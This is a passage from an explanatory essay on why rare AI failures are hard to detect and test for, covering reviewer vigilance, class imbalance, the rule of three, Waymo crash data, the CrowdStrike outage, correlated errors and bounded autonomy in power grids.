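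The same arithmetic applies to an AI that fails once in 1,000 outputs. After 500 outputs each, about 61% of its users would have seen no failures. The rest would have seen at least one, so the AI would look to them at least twice as unreliable as it is. In practice, more than 61% would have seen no failures, because the participants in the experiment saw every outcome they drew, while a user who accepts a wrong output without checking it may never learn that it was wrong.

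People can act differently from what they say about the odds of failure, as Skitka's students did. If operators give a suitably cautious answer when asked how often the AI fails, their organisation still knows little about whether they check it.

### From visual search to AI oversight

Most of this research involves people searching pictures for a known object. But the reasoning about the criterion applies to any yes-or-no judgement made on uncertain evidence, and the effect was strong in the blood-cell experiment, which involved no searching. Caruso and colleagues also cite studies that found the effect when people matched faces or spotted road hazards, but only when they received feedback. It is reasonable to expect the same effect when someone judges whether an AI's recommendation is wrong, but this is an inference with little direct evidence behind it.

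The closest test comes from Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*. About 200 online workers searched for a T among Ls while a simulated AI drew a box around the letter it identified as the T. The AI was right in between 50% and 95% of trials, depending on the group. Sometimes it boxed an L when there was no T, an error that anyone could catch by looking inside the box. People caught nearly all of these errors when the AI was right 50% of the time, but significantly fewer when it was right 95% of the time.

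The prevalence effect would explain this result, but so would complacency, and the experiment cannot separate them. The evidence is also weak, because each person with the 95% accurate AI saw only two errors of this kind, and the decline was not statistically significant in a follow-up with AIs that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. Even an AI that is wrong in only one case in 20 would be far too unreliable to control most safety-critical systems alone.

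People can also miss AI failures that are common. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians and final-year medical students an AI that classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten cases to zero in the last ten. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the participants reported, without prompting, that they had noticed the decline. They still overruled the AI more often than not, classifying 58% of the last ten cases correctly, but the participants who first judged the sounds without the AI had done better on their own. Rarity cannot explain these errors, so making failures more frequent by planting test errors among an AI's outputs would not by itself ensure that people notice them.

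The Claude Code study fits the prevalence effect, since each tester encountered one dangerous command among many harmless ones. But the study had no comparison group that encountered dangerous commands often, so it is unclear how many testers would have caught the command if such commands had been common.

An organisation also cannot assume that the worst errors will be the easiest to spot. In *Putting a human in the loop* (2024), people who could correct an algorithm's estimates of others' performance adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors and 60% of those with the largest. Unless people have another way of knowing the answer, a badly wrong estimate may look as plausible as a right one. Baggage screeners know what a gun looks like, but someone overseeing an AI may not know what its next serious error will look like. Not knowing this lowers their sensitivity to errors as well as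 raising their criterion for reporting one.

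## Why AI fails in rare conditions and tests do not show it

AI models, like people, are more likely to miss a fault when it is rare. An inspector who never reports a rare fault makes few errors overall, and training can push a model towards the same behaviour.

Suppose one case in 1,000 is faulty. Out of 100,000 cases, 100 have a fault, and a detector that never reports one is right about the other 99,900, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A second detector finds 80 of the 100 faults but raises a false alarm on 1% of the normal cases. It misses 20 faults and raises 999 false alarms, so its accuracy is 99.0%. The detector that finds no faults therefore has the higher accuracy.

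Engineers call this problem class imbalance. To avoid being misled by the 99.9% figure, a buyer can also ask for recall, the share of faults the detector finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are real. The first detector has a recall of zero. The second has a recall of 80% but a precision of about 7%, or roughly 12 false alarms for each real one, so operators might switch it off.

The imbalance also affects what a model learns. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce its average error on a set of examples. If 999 in 1,000 examples are normal, the average depends almost entirely on them. Engineers can make each fault count 999 times as much, but this adds no information. A model with only five examples of a certain fault may learn to identify it by something those five happen to share, such as the camera that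 took the pictures. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) lists the shortage of rare failures in training data among the obstacles to using machine learning in cars. The shortage is even more extreme for software that predicts satellite collisions, because so few have ever happened.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Some conditions are missing from the training data altogether. A difference between the conditions in training and those in use is called distribution shift. The model still produces an output in the new conditions, but the output may not show that it is a guess.

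Suppose a model uses a pump's temperature to estimate the chance that a bearing is failing, and its training data ran from 60 to 100 °C. It gives a 50% chance of a fault at 80 °C, and the odds fall by a factor of about 2.7 for every 5 °C below that, so the chance at 70 °C is 12%. If the sensor breaks and reads 0 °C while the pump overheats, the same formula gives a chance of about one in nine million. An engineer would know that a hot pump cannot be at 0 °C, but the model only applies its formula, which gives more extreme answers the further the reading is from 80 °C.

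Neural networks are more complicated but can fail in a similar way. An image classifier usually divides a total score of 100% among the categories it was built with, so it has to assign one of them even to an object that belongs to none, sometimes with a high score. Language models can also be overconfident. On very hard exam questions, many models from early 2025 gave wrong answers with high confidence instead of expressing uncertainty.

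This weakens the common safeguard of letting the AI handle the cases it is confident about and passing the rest to a person. The case with the broken sensor would never reach the person. A simple check that rejects readings outside the training range would catch it, but would miss a new combination of readings that are each normal.

### Right once and right every time

A model can also fail occasionally in ordinary conditions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly.

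The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They scored 100% when one success in several attempts was enough, so they were able to answer correctly. But they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeat and every variant. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient score and the strict one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues built their benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so it overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general. It is better evidence that testing a model once on each question does not measure how consistently it answers correctly. A system that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, has only about a 5% chance of making 100 decisions without a mistake. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models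 more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text. This is a reason for caution about using general-purpose models to monitor camera feeds, but it is weak evidence about the specialised vision systems in cars or scanners.

When failures are scattered among ordinary cases, an operator cannot prepare for them by learning which situations are dangerous. Testers can easily repeat ordinary cases, so they quickly find an error that occurs in 3% of tries, but not one that occurs once in a million.

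### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

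*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. At that confidence level, 3,000 trials without a failure show only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) gives the general bound as −ln(*α*)/*n*, where *α* is the accepted risk of being wrong. For 99.99% confidence, the bound is about 9.2/*n*. A single failure raises the 95% bound from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

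The rule assumes that the test cases resemble those the system will meet in use. A million trials on sunny days give no bound on the failure rate in fog. The rule also assumes that the tester recognises every failure, which is difficult if the tester is prone to the same lapses of attention as an operator.

The most demanding systems would take impractically long to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement like those for aircraft controls, a failure probability of one in a billion for a 10-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. If ten copies were tested at once, the first failure would take about a billion hours, or 114,155 years, to appear. With 10,000 copies it would take 114 years, and a single failure would still be weak evidence about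 the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined whether engineers could test less by predicting, from how a program improves as its faults are fixed, when it will be good enough. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to fix 23 faults to meet the one-in-a-billion target. The last fault would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

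The expected test time is much shorter for systems that make decisions infrequently and that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would fall to 1.3 years. A model that reads medical scans is closer to this case than a flight controller is, and today's engineers could spread the tests over thousands of processors. But they would still need an enormous number of new scans with known correct answers.

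### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that more data helps far less than one might expect in training or testing a model for rare conditions, because nearly all the data a self-driving car collects comes from uneventful driving and contains almost no information about crashes.

Liu and Feng argue that training becomes noisy when critical examples are rare. A training program averages the contributions of many examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which it should adjust the parameters. In Liu and Feng's model, the contributions of normal examples cancel out on average, but they vary from one example to the next and so add noise. Only the critical examples contribute consistently. If a share *ρ* of the examples is critical, including the normal ones makes the variance of the estimate at least 1/*ρ* times as large as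 with the critical examples alone. When one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the adjustments mostly follow noise.

The factor of 1/*ρ* depends on the assumption that normal and critical examples contribute similar amounts. Liu and Feng consider this most plausible at the start of training. Once a network handles normal driving well, those examples should contribute little and the network's mistakes should contribute a lot, so the true factor is probably lower later in training.

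If the normal examples mostly add noise, engineers could leave them out, but they would first have to work out which examples are critical. The training data must include near misses as well as crashes, so that the network can learn which actions prevented a crash. Much of the recording that leads up to a crash is as uneventful as any other driving.

The rarity of critical situations matters more because they differ from one another. A driving situation depends on the weather, the light, the road layout and the behaviour of everyone nearby. Ten factors with ten values each give ten billion combinations, and the few critical examples are scattered among them. Liu and Feng note that research on imbalanced images typically deals with ratios of common to rare examples of about 100 to 1, whereas in driving the ratio may be a million to 1. They see the same difficulty in diagnosing rare diseases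 and in testing systems that prevent aircraft collisions.

### Making rare cases common in simulation

Engineers can create rare cases in a simulator instead of waiting for them. If the simulator generates cases as often as they really occur, an event that happens once in a million trips still takes about a million simulated trips to appear. Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing the rare cases more often and then correcting the results for the oversampling.

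Suppose a car's software fails whenever a child runs onto an icy road, which happens on one trip in a million. Engineers set the simulator to make this happen on one trip in ten, which is 100,000 times as often as in reality, so they count each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure. In 1,000 simulated trips they see about 100 failures, which count as 0.001 of a failure. Dividing by 1,000 trips gives the correct rate of one in a million. At the real rate, they would have to simulate about a million trips to see one failure.

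However, the engineers had to know which conditions would cause failures. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that if importance sampling misses one region where the system fails, the estimate can be far too low while the usual measure of its error looks fine. Suppose a system fails when the temperature is more than 4 standard deviations above average or more than 3 below. The engineers know only about the failures in hot conditions, so they centre their simulated temperatures on the upper limit. They will estimate a failure rate of about 3 in 100,000. The true rate is about 138 in 100,000, but their simulator will almost never produce a temperature low enough to reveal the other failures.

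Arief and colleagues propose a method that draws a deliberately wide boundary around the failures it finds, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate. This limit is guaranteed only if the failure region has a certain regular shape, which engineers may not be able to confirm for a complex system. Liu and Feng report a further obstacle, that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables, which has mostly confined the technique to short scenes with few road users.

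The simulator can also be wrong. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) argues that proving a simulator accurate is as hard as proving the car safe. In the paper's example, a new version of a car very occasionally makes an odd manoeuvre, which confuses human drivers and causes a crash. A simulator that perfectly predicted an earlier version's crash rate may not include the drivers' reaction, because no car had provoked it before.

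Simulation is good at showing how a system handles dangers that somebody has already identified. When the robotaxi company Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, its simulated car avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But people caused those crashes, so the exercise could not reveal new kinds of crash that only an AI would cause.

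### Proof and redundancy

Formal proof avoids the need to count failures by showing mathematically that a program can never do certain things. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, applied it to the part of a self-driving car that plans its movements. They turned the legal duty of care into precise rules that require the car to leave room for other people's reasonable mistakes. A car that follows the rules will never cause a crash, although another driver may still hit it.

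The proof assumes that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. If the cameras miss a pedestrian, the car will plan a path that is safe only if the pedestrian is not there. Perception uses neural networks, and nobody can fully define what a correct answer is for them, let alone prove that they always give it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore rely on redundancy, with at least two independent systems able to detect any object.

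Redundancy would greatly reduce the testing needed if the systems were independent. To keep joint failures below one in a billion hours, each of two independent systems would need to fail no more than about once in 32,000 hours, a rate engineers can test. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that around 100,000 hours of driving data would be enough.

Gottschalk and colleagues tested the assumption that redundant systems fail independently by separately training neural networks with different data and designs. Even the most diverse networks made errors that were correlated at close to 0.60 (0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together). At that correlation, two systems that each failed once in 32,000 hours would fail together about once in 53,000 hours, roughly 19,000 times the target rate. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation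 but did not make them independent. These were small academic tasks, such as recognising handwritten characters, so the figure for real cars may be quite different. Still, a manufacturer that relies on redundancy has to measure the correlation, which again means waiting for rare joint failures.

### Evidence from a large fleet

A big enough fleet can accumulate the miles. Waymo's *Safety Impact* data cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas up to June 2026. They compare Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

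| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval around three crashes only goes up to about nine, less than a sixth of the human figure. Waymo called the data "unequivocal" in September 2026, which is a fair description of the injury data.

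Waymo has an interest in the result, but the crash counts come from federally required reports that other researchers can download to repeat the analysis. Insurance claims support the same conclusion. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims in 25.3 million miles than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than recent cars with modern driver assistance.

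Part of Liu and Feng's case is also out of date. In 2022 they wrote that self-driving cars were still significantly less safe than human drivers, and they blamed the curse of rarity. Waymo's record has since shown that a company can overcome this problem for crashes that human drivers have once every few million miles.

Deaths are rarer, and Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate of fatal crashes at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that Waymo's rate was below about 1.1 per 100 million, roughly the rate for human drivers. One fatal crash would raise that bound to about 1.7. Showing that Waymo had cut the fatal crash rate by 95%, as it did for serious injuries and deaths combined, would take close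 to 5 billion miles without a fatal crash. These comparisons are rough because the national rate includes freeways and rural roads. The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely only if fatal crashes have much the same causes as crashes that seriously injure people.

The comparison with human drivers is inconclusive even for some less severe outcomes. Waymo's cars had nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, compared with an expected 13 for human drivers, but the difference is not statistically significant.

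The data also cover a limited range of conditions. They compare crashes on surface streets only, and none of the cities has much snow. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways because the company's cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars entered one closed section of Highway 101, and that the problem had recurred despite corrective measures. Waymo said the Highway 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It then stopped freeway driving nationwide, which it had allowed in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway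 rides in California once that year.

Waymo's excellent record on city streets did not reveal its problem with freeway construction zones, which appeared when the public was already using the service. The ban does not show that Waymo is more dangerous than human drivers on freeways, because it has driven too few miles there to compare.

### When the software changes

Evidence from a fleet applies to the software that drove the miles, which may not be the software in the cars today. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that changing one line of the planning code means starting the test again, because the change may have introduced a new failure. That seems too strict for a small change to a separate component, but more reasonable for a retrained neural network, whose new parameters can alter its response to any situation.

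Waymo's figures combine all its software releases, because dividing the miles among them would make each result less certain. The fleet covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or roughly 4 million a week, so a release used for four weeks would drive about 16 million miles. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, and a release with as many would soon stand out. But human drivers would have only three or four crashes with a serious injury or death. If a release had none, that would be barely enough evidence that it has fewer of these crashes than people do, and no useful evidence about deaths.

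*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study that found 80% fewer injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles than among human drivers. After 271.3 million miles, the reduction was 82%. That it has lasted through years of updates suggests that Waymo's checks on new releases work well for common crashes. The checks may also work for rare crashes, but the crash data cannot yet show whether they do.

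New conditions add to the uncertainty. In July 2026 Waymo announced it had begun testing its system on a different car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. It also said it would soon drive without a specialist in four more cities, including Denver, where it snows every winter.

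## How one failure reaches many people

A failure is far-reaching when one cause harms many people or does damage that nobody can repair. This can happen in three ways. In a common-mode failure, one cause makes many units fail together, or a system and its backup. In a cascade, the failure of one part overloads the next, as happened to power lines in the North American blackout of 2003. An irreversible failure may involve only one or two machines, but nobody can undo its effects, as when satellites collide and scatter debris in orbit.

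### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' Windows computers a small file describing new kinds of attack to look for, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the file affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to companies that run critical services.

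In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239, including fetal monitoring and access to scans, had a direct role in patient care. The researchers probed the hospitals' systems over the internet, so they could not tell whether the outage injured anyone. Some of the disruptions may have had other causes, but probably not many, because failures in one set of connections to patient records jumped from about 6 a day to 128.

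CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch. The file required the security software to compare 21 pieces of data, but the software supplied only 20. The mismatch had been there since February. Tests missed it because the test files had a wildcard in the 21st position, which accepts anything, so the software never read that item. The July file was the first to require a specific value there. An automatic checker approved the file because the checker was also designed for 21 items.

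Companies distribute AI models in much the same way as CrowdStrike distributed its faulty file, by copying one file to many machines. No AI made a decision in the incident, and CrowdStrike states that the file was separate from the AI in its product. The incident was also a case of over-reliance by an organisation. CrowdStrike explains that it released the file because of an earlier stress test, trust in the automatic checker and the success of the four previous releases. Even if those four were typical, four successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 53%.

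### Different products with the same weakness

An organisation can protect itself against a common-mode failure by using a backup from a different maker, provided the two products fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this condition in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, for which 27 students separately wrote the same missile-defence program. In a million tests, 23 programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance, and in some tests eight failed together.

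In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI. At least two programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every version had to interpret.

Using several versions still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million tests, and 68% of the groups never failed. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found a smaller benefit across 224 programming problems. Majority votes among five AI-written versions raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88%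 to 91%. This was 44% of the gain possible if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

More accurate models may also make worse backups for each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched.

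*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. But even perfect forecasters would have matching errors. If an event had a 70% chance of happening, they would all forecast 70% and be off by the same amount whether or not it happened. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that models can seem to depend on one another only because some questions are hard for all of them. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because changing supplier does not make a hard case easier. But a joint failure is equally dangerous to someone relying on both systems, whatever its cause.

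### Cascades and irreversible harm

Suppose each failure in a network causes *r* further failures on average. If *r* is less than 1, one initial failure leads to a total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

failures. That is two failures when *r* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. When *r* is 1 or more, the cascade can continue until it runs out of parts to affect. The same AI error can therefore be trivial in a network with plenty of spare capacity and disastrous in one without it. A company that trusts its AI to run equipment closer to its limits may save money for years while *r* rises unnoticed.

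People can correct a mistake after seeing its effects only if they can undo the action. Otherwise, they have to check it beforehand. Many failures are only partly reversible. CrowdStrike withdrew its file quickly, but staff had to repair the crashed computers by hand, one at a time. According to Tully and colleagues, 58% of the hospital services recovered within six hours, while 8% took more than two days. Patients had also missed care that repairing the computers could not restore. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI systems that carry out long tasks, has a separate category for effects like these, which remain after the system is restored.

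### Expected harm

The danger from missed AI errors depends on four quantities:

expected harm = *N* × *p* × *m* × *h*

The expected harm from missed errors is *N* × *p* × *m* × *h*, where *N* is the number of times people use the AI, *p* is the chance that it errs, *m* is the chance that the reviewer misses an error, and *h* is the average harm per missed error. Suppose an AI recommends a million drug doses a year and is wrong once in every 1,000. Pharmacists miss 10% of the errors, and one missed error in five injures a patient. The expected harm is 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20 injuries a year.

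An average like this does not show whether the harm comes all at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use separate systems, each of which fails for one day in a century. About ten hospitals a year lose their system for a day. If the hospitals instead share one system with the same failure rate, they all lose it on the same day, once a century. The average is still ten hospital-days a year. But when one hospital's system fails, its patients can go to a nearby hospital, and engineers everywhere can learn from the failure. When all the systems fail together, there is nowhere to send the patients, and the hospitals may have given up their paper procedures after decades without a failure. Sharing a system therefore raises *h*, even if the system is just as reliable.

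### When the AI and the reviewer fail together

In the formula, *m* has to be the reviewer's miss rate on the cases the AI gets wrong. An organisation may know only the reviewer's overall miss rate, which is too low if the reviewer and the AI tend to fail on the same hard cases.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) illustrates this with software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The paper's figures are invented but realistic, and cover only patients who have cancer.

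| Type of case | Share of cancers | Software misses | Reader misses when software does | Reader misses when software does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

Overall, the software misses 10.4% of the cancers and the reader misses 18.9%. From the table, both miss 4.8%, with 0.9 × 0.07 × 0.18 = 1.1% coming from the easy cases and 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.90 = 3.7% from the difficult ones. Multiplying the two overall rates would give only 2.0%. The reader misses 46% of the cancers that the software misses, compared with 18.9% of all cancers.

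The general rule is

P(both fail) = P(AI fails) × P(reviewer fails) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the software and the radiologists tend to fail on the same cases, and here it is 2.8 percentage points. It would be negative if the software were especially good at the cases that people find hard. A hospital might therefore do better with software that scores worse overall but has different weaknesses from its radiologists.

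### Is a more reliable AI more dangerous?

Some researchers argue that improving an AI can make it and its reviewer perform worse together. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer. A company might therefore rationally choose a less reliable AI to keep its staff engaged. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, likewise argues that a better algorithm can produce worse joint results because people put in less effort.

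The effect on safety depends on how far the AI's error rate falls and how many more of its errors the reviewer misses. Suppose the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the reviewer goes from missing 20% of errors to missing all of them. In a million uses, the old AI makes 10,000 errors and the reviewer misses 2,000. The new AI makes 100 errors and the reviewer misses all 100. Undetected errors fall twentyfold even though the reviewer no longer catches any.

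If a reviewer used to miss a fraction *m* of the AI's errors, lost vigilance can multiply undetected errors by at most 1/*m*. That limit is five for a reviewer who used to miss 20% and a hundred for one who used to miss 1%. Lost vigilance is therefore more likely to outweigh improvements in the AI where human checking was excellent and the AI has improved only modestly.

In the twentyfold example, the new AI is more dangerous only if the product of *N* and *h* rises more than twentyfold. Use can grow that much when a company can copy the AI cheaply. Waymo's cumulative driverless mileage grew about 38-fold between the two safety comparisons described earlier. But if those trips would otherwise have had human drivers, who crash more often, the growth probably reduced injuries overall. Growth adds to the danger when people use the AI for things they would not otherwise have done, such as drone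 flights that would not have been worth the cost of a pilot.

Naito argues in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) that where errors are severe, society tolerates only a certain number of failures, however low the error rate. If use triples, the error rate halves, and reviewers catch the same share of errors, undetected errors rise by half. Naito expects the volume of work to outgrow human review mainly where anyone can submit material, as with patent applications. A hospital's volume of diagnoses depends on its caseload, which better software is unlikely to increase twentyfold.

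Harm per failure is unlikely to rise twentyfold while the AI does the same job in the same place. It could if managers respond to a good record by extending the AI from one site to a whole network, letting it act without approval, or removing the manual backup. An organisation can improve its AI without making any of these changes to how it is used.

Between full vigilance and none, reviewers may trade safety for speed. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a reviewer who needs *κ* minutes on average to find an error that is present. Fixing the error takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes later. By the same reasoning as in the earlier calculation of when checking pays, a sensible reviewer stops when the chance of a remaining error falls to

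*κ*/(*c* − *R*)

With *κ* = 5, *R* = 10 and *c* = 600, this is about 0.85%. An AI that errs in 10% of drafts and one that errs in 1% would leave the same share of errors in the finished work, because the reviewer would spend less time checking the better one's drafts. Safety improves only when the AI's own error rate falls below 0.85%. In a safety-critical system *c* is much larger, so the threshold is much lower.

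In this model, better AI is more dangerous only if reviewers also become overconfident. A reviewer who believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is can let through up to ten times as many errors. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer checking business briefs. When told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. People may respond differently.

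### Why average accuracy misleads

An AI's average accuracy counts every error equally, but some errors are more likely to get past the reviewer and some do more harm. In the mammogram example, suppose engineers can cut the software's misses tenfold on either the easy cases or the difficult ones. The software would miss 4.7% of cancers if they improved the easy cases and 6.7% if they improved the difficult ones. But Strigini and colleagues calculate that the reader would miss 18.7% of cancers if the engineers improved the easy cases and 17.1% if they improved the difficult ones. The less accurate software is better for patients because it helps more with the difficult cases, where the reader needs help.

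Differences in how much harm each error does can matter even more. In an example from Lijo, an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors in every 100 tasks, so it is worth using only if the average error loses less than 600 minutes. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 lose an hour each and the other one loses a million minutes. The average loss is then about 1,060 minutes, and the tool does more harm than good. But a company that examined 500 past errors would probably see only the one-hour errors and conclude that the tool saved ten times as much time as it lost.

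To avoid this mistake, an organisation can calculate *N* × *p* × *m* × *h* separately for each kind of case and add the results. It may have to estimate the figures for rare, severe cases from engineering knowledge, since its records will contain few or no such cases.

### Systemic surprise and bounded autonomy

Some crises will go beyond what a system's designers assumed. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) call this "systemic surprise" in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*. An AI can handle ordinary swings in electricity demand because its training data contain thousands of them. But when several failures combine in a new way, it may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Electricity and communications support most other infrastructure, so an error in either can spread widely.

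Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that AI in critical infrastructure should have bounded autonomy, acting freely only within limits that people set. They would let it act alone where humans are too slow, such as when balancing a grid within milliseconds. A person would supervise it during steady operation and approve high-consequence steps, such as restoring service after a failure. In a crisis, people would set the goals and limits themselves.

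The paper is conceptual and does not test this arrangement. It acknowledges that stress and information overload impair human judgement in a crisis, and by Bainbridge's argument the people taking over are also likely to be out of practice. Someone also has to notice the surprise in time, and the AI may give no sign that anything is unusual.

Fixed limits avoid some of these problems because they reduce *h* even when nobody notices the error, but they also block the occasional drastic action that would have been right. Whoever sets the limits must also account for common-mode failure. If 100,000 home batteries run the same software and each may change its output by no more than 5 kilowatts, a single error can still shift 500 megawatts at once, about as much as a power station produces. The operator therefore also needs a limit on the batteries' combined change in output.

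## Electricity grids

Grid operators follow the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid to keep running safely after losing any one element, such as a power line or a generator. They apply it from control rooms, where they also balance supply and demand. If generation falls short of demand, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal value (50 hertz in Europe, 60 in North America), and a large drop can damage generators. Operators must also keep voltages within limits and prevent congestion, in which a line carries too much power, heats up and sags.

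To relieve congestion, operators can reroute power by switching lines, change the output of power stations, use batteries or cut consumption slightly. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) wrote that operators mostly found these remedies from experience and checked them in a simulator before acting.

Suppose two parallel lines supply a city and each can carry 1,000 megawatts (MW). If each carries 600 MW, neither is overloaded, but losing one would put 1,200 MW on the other. To satisfy the N-1 criterion, the operator must limit the total to 1,000 MW. If one line then fails, the city still has power, but losing the second line would black it out. The operator must therefore prepare for the next loss straight away. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), NERC, which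 sets reliability standards for North American grids, gave operators at most 30 minutes to do this.

In some areas, operators prepare for two losses at once, for example where two lines hang from the same towers and one lightning strike could disable both. An AI that gives orders to many power stations links them in a similar way, because one error could affect them all. An operator who checks only for the loss of one station at a time would overlook that risk.

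### Why data on near-collapse is scarce

Because operators follow the N-1 criterion, their records contain few examples of a grid close to collapse. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation, says in its *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) that grids are an ideal source of training data because they run around the clock and many operating conditions repeat. That is true of routine operation, but the repetition adds little information about emergencies.

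Emergencies also differ from one another. In 2003, a NERC model of the eastern North American grid included about 55,000 lines and transformers and 6,000 generators. Testing the loss of each element would take about 61,000 simulations, every pair about 1.9 billion, and every group of three about 38 trillion. Engineers can concentrate on the most likely combinations, but they may leave out one that later occurs.

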